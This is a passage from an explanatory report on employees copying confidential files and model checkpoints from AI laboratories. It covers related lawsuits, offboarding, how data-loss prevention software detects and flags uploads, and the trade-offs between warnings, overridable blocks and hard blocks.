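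Apple replied that it trains staff to keep work and personal files apart, gives them a separate iCloud account for work, and does not pursue people who keep files by accident. It says its case concerns deliberate theft. Both companies' versions could be partly true. A company can have a sensible policy that busy employees ignore, and some of those employees may also steal. But if Apple did encourage the practice OpenAI describes, storing files that way did not break the rules and so was not convenience copying. A former employee who still has such files would have a much better excuse for storing them than for opening them at a new job.

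| Accuser and accused | Main allegation | What judges have decided |
|---|---|---|
| xAI against Li | Uploaded source code to a personal cloud account | Restraining order; xAI likely to succeed |
| xAI against OpenAI | Encouraged or benefited from theft by departing staff | Dismissed without leave to amend; xAI has appealed |
| Apple against Liu, Tan and OpenAI | Took files and used them to develop devices | Some early access to evidence; no ruling on the claims |
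| OpenAI against Apple | A returning employee took more than 100 files | Nothing yet |

### Offboarding

Employers try to avoid these disputes through offboarding, which includes getting data back and removing access when someone leaves. Verizon recommends starting with people who can reach the most sensitive data, and reviewing what they have recently done with company files when they resign or lose their job. Verizon says these reviews have caught numerous breaches in its dataset, but it does not say how many or estimate how many they miss.

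A review of this kind takes little time. If 200 people at a laboratory can read its model weights and 15% of them leave each year, the security team has 30 reviews to do. At half a day each, that is 15 days of work a year.

The review can miss copying if it covers too short a period. Employees choose when to resign, and may have been talking to the new employer for months beforehand. xAI alleged that its staff downloaded material while they were negotiating job offers, before the company knew they were leaving. A 30-day review could also miss an innocent copy made months earlier. For checkpoints, it makes sense to look back as far as the laboratory's records go, since few people handle them and an old copy may still be valuable.

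The next step is to find and remove the copies. Employees asked to return all company property tend to hand in a laptop and a badge. The employer will learn more by asking about particular places, such as home computers, portable drives, private cloud folders, personal email and chatbot histories. People are more likely to answer honestly if the employer has said, as Apple does, that it won't pursue them over accidental copies.

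OpenAI's complaint about same-day exits illustrates a difficult choice for employers. Departing employees who stay for weeks with full access have time to copy more, but if they are sent home within the hour, work files may remain on their personal devices without anyone having checked. An employer can remove access to sensitive systems at once but keep the person on the payroll for a few days to go through their files with a member of staff.

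Employers should also be careful about how they ask people to delete files. Like the deletions from John Deutch's memory cards, wiping a whole computer can look like a cover-up, even if the former employee did it at the company's request. Employers do better to list the files first and, if they suspect any theft, to have a neutral expert keep a sealed copy.

A departing employee can still have some access after the employer closes their main login. Liu's alleged use of a software bug is an extreme example, but signed links with distant expiry dates and access keys saved in scripts also keep working after the employee leaves. The employer has to cancel these links and keys separately, and should test that old devices can no longer connect.

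Many employers then ask the person to sign a statement that they have returned or deleted everything. The employer usually cannot verify the statement, and a thief will sign it anyway. But signing makes honest people think about where their files are, and it gives the employer stronger evidence if someone later turns out to have knowingly kept a file.

### What the new employer should check

A company that hires someone from a competitor has its own reasons to keep the competitor's files out. A lawsuit over them could be expensive even if the company wins. OpenAI won against xAI but did not recover the fees it asked for. Others could also challenge the company's product by arguing that it contains stolen work.

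The simplest precaution is to tell candidates in writing not to bring or describe confidential material, and to tell interviewers not to ask for it. Li could still have given a presentation, but an interviewer who knew the rule could have stopped him if he had started on something obviously secret.

Work files can also reach a new employer by a less obvious route, through a personal cloud account. If a new employee signs in to a private account on a work laptop, the software may copy everything in it to the laptop, including files from the previous job. The new employer then has a competitor's files without having asked for them. It can avoid this by blocking personal accounts on work devices, or by asking new staff to remove old work files from their accounts first.

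If such files turn up anyway, the company should isolate them, stop staff from reading them and have its lawyers contact the previous employer. Judge Lin's ruling protects passive recipients, but a company that reads the files and uses what it learns is no longer passive. A company that has been warned will also find it harder to plead ignorance. Apple says it contacted OpenAI about its concerns in February 2026, five months before it sued, and never received a reply.

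An AI laboratory should apply the same caution to model files. A researcher who brings a useful adapter or a half-trained checkpoint from a previous job may think of it as a personal tool. Someone should ask where the file came from before anyone loads it onto the laboratory's computers.

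## How data-loss prevention detects a copy

An employer can review what a departing employee copied only if it has records of the copying, and those records usually come from data-loss prevention (DLP) software. Suppose a researcher at an AI laboratory uploads a report on a model test from her work laptop to her own Google Drive folder so she can work on it at the weekend. The software has to detect the upload, classify the file, identify who owns the folder and check all this against the employer's rules. If the upload matches a rule, somebody still has to decide whether it matters.

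### Where the software can observe the upload

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures bank deposits, has used a DLP tool that covered the three usual places: files on shared network drives, outgoing emails and web uploads, and files that staff copy to removable media such as memory sticks (FDIC OIG, *The FDIC's Process for Identifying and Reporting Major Information Security Incidents*, 2016). A follow-up report by the agency's inspector general adds printing (FDIC OIG, 2017).

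A small program on the researcher's laptop can record which file the browser opened, which folder the file came from and which website received it. The program works at home as well as in the office, but only on devices where the employer has installed it.

The upload may also pass through the company's internet gateway. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the gateway can read the file only if the employer has set it up to decrypt traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. Otherwise it records little more than the name of the website and the amount of data.

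The employer can also scan its own cloud storage and read the logs, which may show that the researcher downloaded the report ten minutes before the upload. It has no access to her private folder, so it can't check whether the file is still there or whether she has shared it.

### How the software classifies the file

The simplest method looks for patterns in text. Suppose the report's appendix contains the card number 4111 1111 1111 1111, a dummy that programmers use for testing. The software finds 16 digits and applies a standard check. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of ten, and here it is 30. One in ten random 16-digit numbers would also pass, so a rule may require a word such as "expires" nearby. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *How to Test a File Against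 DLP Sensitive Information Types* (2026), Microsoft 365 has more than 300 standard definitions like this, which Microsoft has refined over the years to deal with mismatches.

Exact matching compares the file with a list of the employer's own records. A pattern for five-digit staff numbers would also match American zip codes, but exact matching flags a number only if it belongs to an employee. A real staff number may still be the same as a zip code, such as 48213 in Detroit, so the rule could also require the employee's surname. The list is sensitive, so Microsoft uses a hashed version, which replaces the records with codes calculated from them.

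Document fingerprinting recognizes a standard form by its fixed wording. Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting* gives the example of a blank patent template, which the software turns into a rule for finding completed ones. Suppose the laboratory's blank test report has 200 characteristic phrases and the researcher's file contains 180 of them, or 90%. A rule that requires an 80% match would recognize the file.

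Trained classifiers are machine-learning models that identify documents with no fixed form. The laboratory might supply 100 old test reports and 100 unrelated documents, and the classifier learns to score new files by how closely they resemble the reports. Microsoft has offered more than 70 ready-made classifiers for material such as legal agreements and intellectual property. The score measures only resemblance, so a published paper on the same subject might score as highly as a secret report.

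Detection by label requires no analysis of the text. If someone has marked a report "Confidential", the software reads the label and applies the rule for confidential files. It also applies that rule to harmless files marked by mistake, and it misses confidential files that nobody has marked.

Employers can combine these methods and set a minimum number of matches, because one card number in a file may be the employee's own, but 500 probably belong to customers.

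### Company and personal accounts on the same service

The researcher's private Google Drive folder and her employer's have the same web address, so the name of the service does not show which folder received the file. Blocking the address would stop approved work too.

The software therefore has to identify the account. Each organization's area of a cloud service generally has its own identifier, and a signed-in user has an account name, often an email address. A program on the laptop, or a gateway that can read the traffic, compares these details with a list of approved accounts. If the researcher uses a folder that syncs to the cloud, the laptop program can look up which account the folder belongs to. Her address ends in gmail.com and isn't on the list, so the software classifies the destination as personal.

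Some destinations belong to neither the employee nor the employer, such as a shared folder at a partner university. If nobody adds the folder to the list of allowed destinations, the software will flag approved sharing as a violation.

Many people also have both personal and employer-managed accounts. Netskope's 2026 report on cloud threats found that 47% of people using generative AI services at work had used personal accounts, 62% had used employer-managed accounts, and 9% had used both. Verizon's higher figure for non-corporate accounts comes from different data. A browser can be signed in to both accounts at once, so a person can easily upload a file to the wrong one. The software may correctly identify the account as personal, but that doesn't show whether the upload was a convenience copy or a mistake.

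Uploads to personal storage are also too common for each one to warrant an investigation. Netskope reports that in the average organization 31% of users upload data to personal cloud apps each month.

### From a rule to an analyst

A rule combines conditions about the content, the destination and the person with an action to take. The researcher's upload might meet a rule like this:

| Part of the rule | Setting | The researcher's upload |
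|---|---|---|
| Content | "Confidential" label, or at least ten card numbers | Has the label and one card number |
| Destination | Any account not on the approved list | Personal account |
| Person | All staff without a recorded exception | No exception |
| Action | Record the event, warn the user and alert the security team | All three happen |

The alert goes into a queue for a security analyst to review. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring Triage Process for AI DLP Alerts* recommends checking what actions the policy took and whether the user overrode it. The analyst might then close the alert as approved work, contact the researcher or her manager, or pass the case to investigators.

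Some employers use AI to sort alerts before staff review them. Microsoft's *Automate the triage of potential data and user risks to prioritize alerts* describes an agent that marks alerts as "Needs attention" or "Less urgent" and explains why. An administrator can tell it in ordinary language what to prioritize, such as files about a named project, and can correct its choices. The agent became generally available in December 2025, according to Microsoft's *Data Security Triage agent in DLP is generally available worldwide* (2025). A laboratory could tell it to rank every alert about model files first, but the agent can sort only the alerts that the rules produce.

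### Why checkpoints are harder to recognize

If the researcher uploads a checkpoint instead of a report, the methods that read text can't detect it. A checkpoint stores its weights in binary, not as written digits. If every byte of a 140 GB checkpoint were random, the chance that it contained a run of 16 written digits would be about one in 240 billion. Fingerprinting fails too, because it compares wording. Microsoft's version requires a template with between 256 and 204,800 characters of text.

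Detection relies on the file's type, size, origin and label. Some common model formats start with a list of the tables of weights and their dimensions, which distinguishes them from a video or a database. But neither format nor size reliably distinguishes a secret model from the public ones that AI researchers handle every day.

| Sign | Secret checkpoint | Public model | Video archive | Secret adapter |
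|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model file format | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unusually large | Yes | Often | Often | No |
| Came from restricted model storage | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the laboratory keeps adapters there |
| Restricted label | Yes, if the storage adds it | No | No | Yes, if the storage adds it |

A file's origin is the most useful sign. For project data, Microsoft recommends labels based on location, such as a default label for everything in a document library. A laboratory could do the same with its model storage, so that each new checkpoint or adapter automatically gets a restricted label. Many model formats have no standard place for a security label, so the laboratory may have to keep it in the storage system and record each copy someone makes from there.

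A laboratory can also identify exact copies with a digest, a short code calculated from the whole file. Calculating the digest of a 140 GB checkpoint at one gigabyte per second takes just over two minutes. A compressed or fine-tuned version has a different digest, so the software that creates the version should add its digest to the list of known digests.

Researchers often work with checkpoints on a computing cluster, which monitoring software on their laptops doesn't cover. To detect copying there, the laboratory needs records from the storage system and from the cluster's internet connections, where it can also limit how much data leaves. No DLP vendor or AI laboratory appears to have published figures on how accurately its tools detect checkpoints.

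### False alarms and unread alerts

Even an accurate rule can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. If a laboratory's staff make 10,000 uploads a month and five contain a restricted checkpoint, a rule that catches all five but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 105 alerts, fewer than one in 20 of them real. If adding a condition about the file's origin cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, there will be about six alerts, five of them real.

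The FDIC's results were much worse than those in this example. From September 2015 to February 2016, its tool flagged 604,178 events, and staff passed 91 of them to the agency's incident response team.

| Kind of event | Flagged | Passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Copies to removable media | 389,338 | 29 |
| Emails and web uploads | 105,678 | 59 |
| Files open to too many people on the internal network | 109,162 | 3 |
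| Total | 604,178 | 91 |

The 91 cases are 0.015% of the total, but the other 99.985% were not necessarily false alarms. Every event was supposed to get a manual review, but the one person reviewing them, working eight hours a day, five days a week, would have had about six seconds for each. Staff therefore limited their reviews of removable media to people who had recently left, and never looked at most of the rest.

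The FDIC began monitoring removable media in September 2015, when staff used it routinely and faced few restrictions. In March 2016 it prohibited copying to removable media unless a division or office director approved an exception. By late June, only 6% of network accounts had permission. Banning routine copying is a harsh way to reduce alerts, and it works only if staff have another way to move their files.

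FDIC OIG also describes a case in which the tool correctly flagged copying. A bank specialist in Florida copied more than 1,200 documents to a personal memory stick in September and October 2015. The tool's operator reported this on October 23, eight days after the specialist had left and more than five weeks after the first copies. The former employee repeatedly denied copying anything or owning such a device, but a lawyer returned the stick in December. The tool had counted over 90,000 possible Social Security numbers. Staff first confirmed at least 10,000 different ones, and later put the number of people potentially affected at 40,354, less than half the tool's count.

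FedScoop's *FDIC mitigating risks of ‘inadvertent’ insider breach* reports a quicker case from February 2016, in which a departing employee accidentally downloaded data on 44,000 bank customers. The tool detected the download within three days, and she returned the device the next day. But according to Biometric Update's *Insiders compromised FDIC data*, the agency had not carried out the priority review for at least 43% of the contractors who left in the year to September 2016.

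False-alarm figures are hard to compare because organizations define false positives differently. For Microsoft, a false positive is a file that the software wrongly identifies as sensitive. The FDIC also used the term when staff had a legitimate business reason to copy a sensitive file. An employer that counts only the first kind will report a lower rate than one that counts both, even if its analysts waste just as much time.

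More recent surveys also found overloaded teams. Microsoft (2024) reported that organizations receive an average of 66 data security alerts a day and review 63% of them, which leaves about 24 unreviewed. These alerts come from DLP and other security tools. Organizations that used AI security tools reported 47 alerts a day, compared with 79 at those that didn't, but the two groups may differ in other ways, and Microsoft sells such tools. In Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), 35% of data security managers chose reducing false positives as a use for AI agents.

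Staffing is part of the problem. The security company Proofpoint found that 31% of organizations relied on part-time staff to run their DLP tools. Proofpoint's *The 2025 Data Security Landscape* (2025) reports that in a separate survey of 1,000 organizations, 21% said they took one to four weeks to resolve a typical incident. A researcher contacted three weeks after an upload may already have made more copies.

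### A few people cause most of the alerts

Proofpoint also found, from its own customers' records, that an average of 1% of users caused 76% of data loss events. A year earlier, its *2024 Data Loss Landscape* put the figure at 88%. In a company of 5,000, the 2025 figure would mean that 50 people caused about three-quarters of the events, averaging about 310 times as many each as their colleagues. Verizon's contributors see a similar pattern, but Verizon gives no percentage.

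Some of this concentration may come from how the software counts events. The FDIC's tool created an event each time a user copied data that matched a keyword or pattern. Someone who copies one folder of 1,000 files could therefore cause more events in a minute than a careless colleague does in a year. People who work with customer records all day will also set off more rules than those who rarely handle them.

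An employer should therefore group the events by person and occasion before deciding who is in the 1%. Talking to each of the 50 for half an hour would then take 25 hours, which is worthwhile if they cause most of the alerts. Suppose 20 of them are on one team that sends test results to a partner through a personal folder because the partner can't open the company's storage. Giving the partner access would remove the reason for those copies and stop the alerts they cause.

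The conversations need repeating because Proofpoint expects the 1% to change from month to month as people join, leave and change jobs. It also warns that the remaining alerts matter, since a thief may take documents gradually. A researcher who copies one checkpoint may trigger only one alert, so a laboratory shouldn't rank cases by alert count alone.

Violations are sometimes spread across more users. At the average organization in Netskope's data, 3% of generative AI users caused 223 violations a month. In the quarter of organizations with the most violations, the average was 2,100 a month, from 13% of users. When one user in eight breaks a rule every month, the employer should probably review the rule or the approved tools before individual users' behavior.

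### Privacy and trust

The employer's case for monitoring is strongest when the data is valuable and impossible to recover. GRC Outlook, a trade publication, gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that needs to prevent the loss of sensitive intellectual property in certain parts of its business. The same could apply to an AI laboratory's model weights. Records can also protect staff, because a researcher accused of theft may need them to show that she copied one file the evening before a deadline.

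Employees can object that the software records much more than theft. A gateway that decrypts web traffic may inspect a medical form someone uploads during a lunch break. The software also has to identify a private account to establish that a cloud folder is personal. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection authorities, accepted in 2017 that monitoring can help prevent the loss of intellectual property. But it warned that staff may not notice such technology as they would a security camera, and that monitoring people who work from home can intrude on their private lives.

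The body advised employers to test first whether the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. The law firm Claeys & Engels explains that this includes keeping any intrusion to a minimum, and that prevention should be given much more weight than detection. Blocking a website, for example, is better than tracking everything staff do online. Consent is rarely a sufficient legal basis, according to Wikborg Rein's *The WP29 Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2018), because few employees can refuse without consequences. An employer can sometimes rely on its legitimate interests instead.

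Another concern is that employers will find new uses for the records. One of Verizon's contributors, whose software runs on almost 270,000 work computers, found that about one employee in 500 had opened material such as extremist content on a company device. Verizon suggests that employers consider whether outsiders could blackmail these people into helping them. That is a security risk, but staff who accepted monitoring to protect files may not have expected their employer to assess how easily they could be blackmailed.

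Monitoring can also make a laboratory less secure if it makes staff lose trust in their employer. Microsoft lists lost trust and obstructed work among the effects of false positives. Worry about being watched was one source of stress for the home workers Posey and Shoss studied. Researchers who expect an accusation are less likely to tell the laboratory about copies on their home computers.

A laboratory can make monitoring less intrusive by watching its model storage closely and ordinary web use lightly. It can exclude banking and medical sites from decryption, tell staff what it records, limit who can read the alerts and delete old records. For most uploads, the software needs to record only that the account is not on the approved list, not its name. If the file is a checkpoint, however, the laboratory will need the name to make sure the researcher deletes the right copy.

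## Warnings, justification prompts and blocks that users can override

When DLP software detects a researcher uploading a confidential report to her own cloud folder, it can let the upload continue, interrupt it or stop it. The response the employer chooses may also affect what she does the next time she has work to finish at home. The table lists the possible responses from mildest to strictest.

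| Response | What the user sees | What the employer records | What a convenience copier will probably do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Nothing | File, destination and time | Copy again, since nobody has objected |
| Notify afterwards | An email or message once the copy exists | The event and the notice | Keep the copy, unless someone asks about it |
| Coach | A warning before the transfer, with the rule and an approved route | Whether the user stopped or continued | Take the approved route if it is about as quick |
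| Require a reason | The same warning with a justification prompt | The reason as well | Give a short, honest reason and continue |
| Soft block | A message that the software has stopped the transfer, with a way to override it | The block, any override and usually a reason | Override it if the deadline is close |
| Hard block | A message with no way to continue | The attempt | Ask for help, wait, or try another channel |

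The last column is a prediction based on the reasons staff give for copying. Coaching differs from a later notice mainly in its timing. By the time an email arrives, the researcher has the report at home and has probably started work on it, so she would probably lose work by deleting it. If the warning appears before the upload, she can switch to an approved route without losing any.

### Overrides in Microsoft Purview

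Purview, Microsoft's software for protecting company data, has three main settings for work computers, called "Audit only", "Block with override" and "Block". Under "Audit only", Purview allows the upload and records it, and the employer can also have it notify the user or alert the security team. "Block with override" combines the soft block with the justification prompt. In email and Office programs, Purview can also display a warning called a policy tip. Microsoft's *Send email notifications and show policy tips for DLP policies* explains that employers want staff to follow the rules but don't want to block them unnecessarily from working.

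Suppose the laboratory has chosen "Block with override" for confidential files. When the researcher tries to upload her report, a message appears in the lower right corner of her screen. The laboratory can write this message, but Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference* gives a limit of 120 characters for the title and 250 for the body. The body can therefore hold about 40 words, enough to name the rule and the approved route but not to explain a policy.

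To continue, the user picks a reason from a menu or types one. The built-in reasons are that the action is part of an established workflow, that a manager has approved it, that access is urgent and the user will tell their manager separately, that the files are not sensitive, or "Other". People usually make convenience copies to finish work at home, which is not among the built-in reasons. Employers can rewrite the options, so a laboratory could add "I need to work on this outside the office" and count how many people choose it. A high count would be a good argument for a faster remote connection.

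If she emailed the report instead, Purview would store her choice and the text she entered in the audit log and in the email's header, the technical information that travels with a message. On Microsoft's file-sharing services, the override option comes with a notice that "all policy overrides are recorded", according to Microsoft's guide for users.

Microsoft considers overrides most useful when an organization first introduces a rule, because the reasons people give help administrators correct it. In its example, a company first uses a rule only to detect personal information and send alerts. After checking that the rule works, the company starts blocking, but lets staff override a block by giving a reason.

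The settings do not always work as an employer might expect:

- In *Purview DLP Behaviours in Outlook Desktop*, a forum thread, one reply explains that Outlook lets people send a message without giving a reason unless an administrator changes its configuration.
- Jain (2026), in *DLP Endpoint Policy “Block with override” not enforcing restriction*, reported that labeled documents went to outside cloud services with no block and no prompt. This is one customer's account, and the cause may have been a mistake in the setup.
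- The restriction on uploads to particular websites works only in Microsoft's Edge browser, or in Chrome and Firefox with an extension that Microsoft provides.
- If a file matches several rules and the strictest one allows an override, overriding it also overrides all the others.

An employer can find most of these problems by giving a harmless file the right label and trying to upload it from several browsers and email programs.

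### How often users stop

Netskope, which sells coaching software, reports that from June 2023 to June 2024, users at its customers stopped what they were doing in 57% of the cases where a coaching message appeared about a generative AI service (Netskope, 2024). In January 2025, it put the figure at 73% (Netskope, 2025). Netskope does not explain the increase. Staff may have become more careful, or customers may have changed their messages or the situations that trigger them.

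Both figures come from the vendor's own records, not from an experiment. They are based on the number of warnings, which can be misleading. If an engineer cancels an upload three times and continues on the fourth, the stop rate is 75%, but the file has still been uploaded. Some people would also have changed their minds without a warning, and others may have cancelled and then sent the same text from a phone.

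The 57% combines people who decided not to send sensitive data with people who decided not to use an unfamiliar AI service. Someone who closes an unknown chatbot and opens the company's own gives up very little. A researcher who wants a checkpoint at home for the weekend has no easy substitute, so she is probably less likely to stop. Neither figure covers files copied to home computers, portable drives or private cloud folders.

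A laboratory could measure the effect on its own staff by showing the message to a random half of them and only logging the same actions by the other half. It would then check whether the data reached an unapproved place by any monitored route in the following week. Purview can run a rule in simulation without showing a message, which would suit the second group. If 90% of copies normally went ahead and the message cut that to 60%, about 30 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a cut to 80% would take about 200 in each. The laboratory should run such a test only with files whose leak it could accept, since the second group's copies will go through.

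Netskope found that only 35% of organizations used coaching to control AI services in early 2025, while 83% blocked at least some services outright.

### Accountability and habituation

A message can stop people who did not know the rule by telling them about it, but people who already know the rule need another reason to stop. One possibility is accountability, because the prompt reminds them that the employer will have a named record of their choice and may ask about it.

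An anecdote in Netskope's *View from the Frontlines* suggests that the wording of a warning matters. One customer changed the button on its warning from "proceed" to "accept the risk", and the share of users who went on to the riskier service changed greatly, though Netskope gives no numbers. According to Netskope, people had been clicking "proceed" without thinking, and the new wording made them read the message. The new button may have worked because it made users feel responsible, or only because it was unfamiliar, in which case the effect would fade as they got used to it.

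Accountability also depends on somebody reading the reasons. In the average organization in Netskope's 2026 data, users or their software agents tried to send data to AI services against the organization's rules 69 times a week. If every attempt produced a prompt and 27% of users continued, a security team would have about 19 reasons to read each week. At five minutes each, that would take about an hour and a half. The quarter of organizations with the most attempts had 300 to 400 a week, which would take seven to nine hours. If nobody reads the reasons, staff will eventually notice that they can always continue by choosing "Other".

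The opposite problem is habituation, in which people stop paying attention to a message they see too often. False alarms make it worse. If the rule in the earlier example, with its 1% false-alarm rate, also showed a pop-up for each alert, staff would see 20 mistaken warnings for every correct one and would learn to click through all of them.

Software makers try to limit repeated warnings. When an action matches several rules, Purview shows only the strictest rule's message. Palo Alto Networks' *End User Coaching* describes a user who tries to upload the same file six times in quick succession but sees one notice, because the software shows only one per incident in 30 seconds. These measures reduce the number of messages about a single action, but someone who does the same thing every week can still get a warning each time.

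Netskope's averages don't show whether its customers' staff heed warnings less as they see more of them. An employer could check by comparing how each person responds to their first warning and their tenth. If 70% of people stop at the first warning but only 30% stop at the tenth, the employer needs fewer and more accurate warnings, and a new button would help only briefly.

### The case for soft blocks

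People who favor soft blocks argue that most copiers mean well, that these people need only an explanation and an approved route, and that hard blocks push copying into channels the employer can't see. Each claim has some support, but the evidence that hard blocks push copying out of sight is weaker than the evidence that most copiers mean well.

**Most copiers probably mean well.** Work-related reasons dominated in the diary study by Posey and Shoss, and convenience was the leading motive for misuse in Verizon's 2026 report. Netskope also attributes data policy violations mainly to trusted insiders who want to be more productive and do not know the policy, but it seems to assign this motive to the whole category without asking the people involved. Even if most copies are well-meant, the theft of one checkpoint could harm a laboratory more than a thousand colleagues copying slide decks for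 convenience.

**An explanation and an approved route are enough.** An explanation helps only people who did not know the rule. The participants in the diary study who knew the rule and broke it anyway needed a quicker way to do their work, so the approved route matters more for them. The best evidence on approved routes comes from AI services. Netskope found that in the year to October 2025, the share of AI users with employer-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%, and the share using personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%.

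According to Netskope, the large shift from personal to managed AI services stopped around March 2026 and then slightly reversed. By July, 56% of AI users used only managed services, 30% only personal ones and 14% both, so one in five users of managed services still used a personal one too. Some of that personal use may have had nothing to do with work, but Netskope took the earlier overlap to mean that employers were not yet offering the convenience or features that staff wanted. An approved service seems to be enough for most people only when it is as good as the unapproved one.

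**Hard blocks may push copying out of sight.** Netskope warns that blocks can lead people to use personal devices or mobile networks, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Its closest evidence concerns the chatbot that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. At the peak, people at 91% of organizations tried to use it, and 75% of organizations blocked it completely. About 0.16% of users in the average organization ran into a block, or 16 people in a company of 10,000. Attempts then declined, which Netskope attributes to fading interest and to users changing their behavior in response to the blocks.

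A decline in attempts doesn't show whether people stopped copying, because the company's network would record the same drop if the 16 people gave up or switched to their phones. The workarounds that Kirlappos and colleagues documented are better evidence, but their interviews do not compare hard blocks with soft ones. A soft block can also drive people to their phones, because they may not want their names in a log. Logging without a message is the only response that gives nobody a new reason to avoid it.

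A hard block on small items may achieve little, because people can easily photograph a page of notes or retype a short function. A checkpoint is too large to copy this way, so the argument that blocks merely lead people to copy by other means is weakest for the most valuable files.

### The determined thief

A thief can override a soft block by choosing a false reason from the menu, such as "My manager has approved this action". The false reason may be useful evidence later, but it won't bring the data back.

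The usual view is that the response should depend on how sensitive the file is. Microsoft's *Configure policy tips for DLP policies* gives an example with several rules for personal information. One rule only notifies the user. Another blocks access when someone shares a document containing more than five pieces of such information inside the organization, but lets the user override the block with a business justification, because staff sometimes need to share this information for their work. Another Microsoft example is a rule for "highly confidential" email that shows a pop-up before sending and allows no override.

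A rough calculation shows when a soft block might be cheaper than a hard one. Suppose that one in every 100 attempts to copy a certain kind of file is a theft, and that a hard block costs each honest employee half a day of work, worth $300. For every 100 attempts, a hard block wastes $29,700 of honest work and prevents one theft, so a soft block is cheaper only if the theft would cost less than about $30,000. If half of all thieves would get around a hard block anyway, that threshold rises to about $60,000. Honest copies can also leak, which lowers it. These inputs are guesses, but they would have to be vastly different for a laboratory to justify a soft block on the weights of an unreleased model.

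Employers can also reduce the cost of a hard block by letting someone else lift it. Purview can forward an email to the sender's manager for approval, and Palo Alto Networks lets users request an exemption through the notice if the employer has turned this on. Honest employees then only have to wait for an answer, while the block still forces a thief to deceive a second person. If the answer usually takes an hour, the cost per attempt in the example falls from $300 to perhaps $75, and the line falls to about $7,500.

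### A slide deck, a fine-tuning script and a checkpoint

| File | What a leak could cost | Suitable response | Approved route to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide deck | Usually little | Coaching, or a soft block if it has a confidential label | A company laptop, or viewing the file in a browser |
| Fine-tuning script | A training method, and any access key in the code | Soft block with a reason; hard block if it contains a key | The company's code storage and AI tools |
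| Checkpoint | The model, permanently | Hard block with a way to request approval | Running the experiment on the cluster from home |

The slide deck is the case best suited to soft blocks. Many copies of it are harmless, the owner can usually explain why she needs a copy, and a hard block would annoy many people to prevent small losses. If the deck describes an unannounced model, its label should put it under a stricter rule.

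The fine-tuning script is harder to judge, because one script may contain nothing that isn't in a public tutorial while another reveals how the laboratory gets its best results. Asking for a reason makes sense here, since the researcher knows which kind she has and the software probably doesn't. The laboratory would have to write a rule for scripts, because by default Purview records activity only for Office, PDF and CSV files. Purview can also warn about or block text that someone pastes into a chatbot, but according to Microsoft, its more advanced methods, such as trained classifiers, don't work on pasted text. A rule for pasted text would have to rely on simpler signs, such as a project name or the pattern of an access key.

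The laboratory should use a hard block for the checkpoint. On laptops, Purview can restrict files it cannot scan and select them by extension, so a laboratory could block the common model formats. Staff could get around this by renaming a file. The rule would also stop them from copying public models, so someone has to grant exceptions quickly. Microsoft warns that blocking a file extension can cause errors in programs that open such files during normal work. For these files, the laboratory should also avoid the Purview investigative feature that saves a copy of any file that triggers a rule, because it would create another copy of the checkpoint to protect.

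Prompts are of little use on the computing cluster, where most checkpoints are stored. Researchers there usually start a copy by typing a command or scheduling an overnight job, so nobody is looking at a screen when the transfer begins. The cluster has to refuse any transfer that wasn't approved beforehand. That is reasonable early in the week, when there is time to get approval, but the researcher in the first example wanted the checkpoint on a Friday because the cluster was full and the experiment was due on Monday. If nobody can approve her request or find her computing time before then, the block will protect the checkpoint, but she will miss her deadline and have a good reason to keep a private copy next time.

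## Telling a convenience copy from theft

A researcher who wants to work at home and one who wants to sell a checkpoint can copy the same file to the same kind of personal account at the same hour. DLP software will log both copies the same way. If a manager asks, both researchers can say they only wanted to work at home.

In a 2022 survey of 614 security practitioners, 52% said they could not tell real data-loss incidents from the ordinary ways staff handle data, according to Security Magazine's *3 in 5 organizations lost data over email in the past year* (2022). The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, ran the survey with Tessian, an email security company. The survey is four years old and Tessian had a product to sell, so the figure is only a rough guide.

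### A base-rate example

Suppose a laboratory's software flags 1,000 people in a year for copying work to personal accounts, and ten of them are thieves. Investigators look for people who copied far more than their task needed. Suppose 80% of the thieves and 10% of the others did this. That makes eight thieves and 99 honest people, so each of these 107 people has a 7.5% chance of being a thief. As with DLP alerts, most of the people who show the sign are innocent, because the software flagged 99 honest people for every thief.

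Investigators then check who renamed the files before sending them. If this sign has the same rates and is independent of the other, on average 6.4 thieves and 9.9 honest people will show both, and the chance of theft rises to 39%. In general, each independent sign multiplies the odds:

new odds of theft = old odds × (rate among thieves ÷ rate among others)

Here the odds of theft rise from 1:99 to 8:99 and then to 64:99. A third sign of the same strength would raise them to 512:99, or an 84% chance.

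In practice, signs of theft are seldom independent, because one cause often produces several of them. An engineer in a hurry may copy a whole folder instead of the three files needed, then compress it into an archive with a new name so that it uploads faster. An investigator could count the excess copying and the renaming as two signs, though the engineer's hurry caused both. If half of the honest people who copied too much also renamed the files, instead of 10%, about 50 honest people and 6.4 thieves would show both signs, and the chance of theft would be 11% instead of 39%.

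The number of thieves among the people flagged is also unknown, and it affects the answer at least as much as the signs do.

| Thieves among 1,000 people flagged | Chance of theft with one sign | With two independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 39% |
| 100 | 47% | 88% |
| 330 | 80% | 97% |

The last row uses the 33% of misuse breaches that Verizon attributed to financial gain. That figure doesn't fit here because it covers confirmed breaches with a known motive, while DLP software flags many people whose copies never reach anyone else. An employer's own records are not much better, because it usually learns that someone was a thief only when the files turn up elsewhere or the person confesses, and it records undetected thieves as honest. The 80% has the same weakness, since an employer can estimate it only from the thieves it caught, who may have been the careless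 ones.

### Signs that investigators use

Investigators look at how much someone copied, when and where they copied it, whether they hid it, whether they had been warned, and how they explained it. Innocent behavior can also produce each of these signs. Prosecutors weigh some of the same factors when officials mishandle classified papers.

An investigator can judge the volume of a copy only by comparing it with the task. Taking five checkpoints looks odd if the researcher had to test one, but not if the test compares five versions. Laboratories often keep records of planned experiments, which can show within minutes how many checkpoints the researcher needed. People also copy too much because they do not know which files they will need, or because a synchronized folder copies all its contents.

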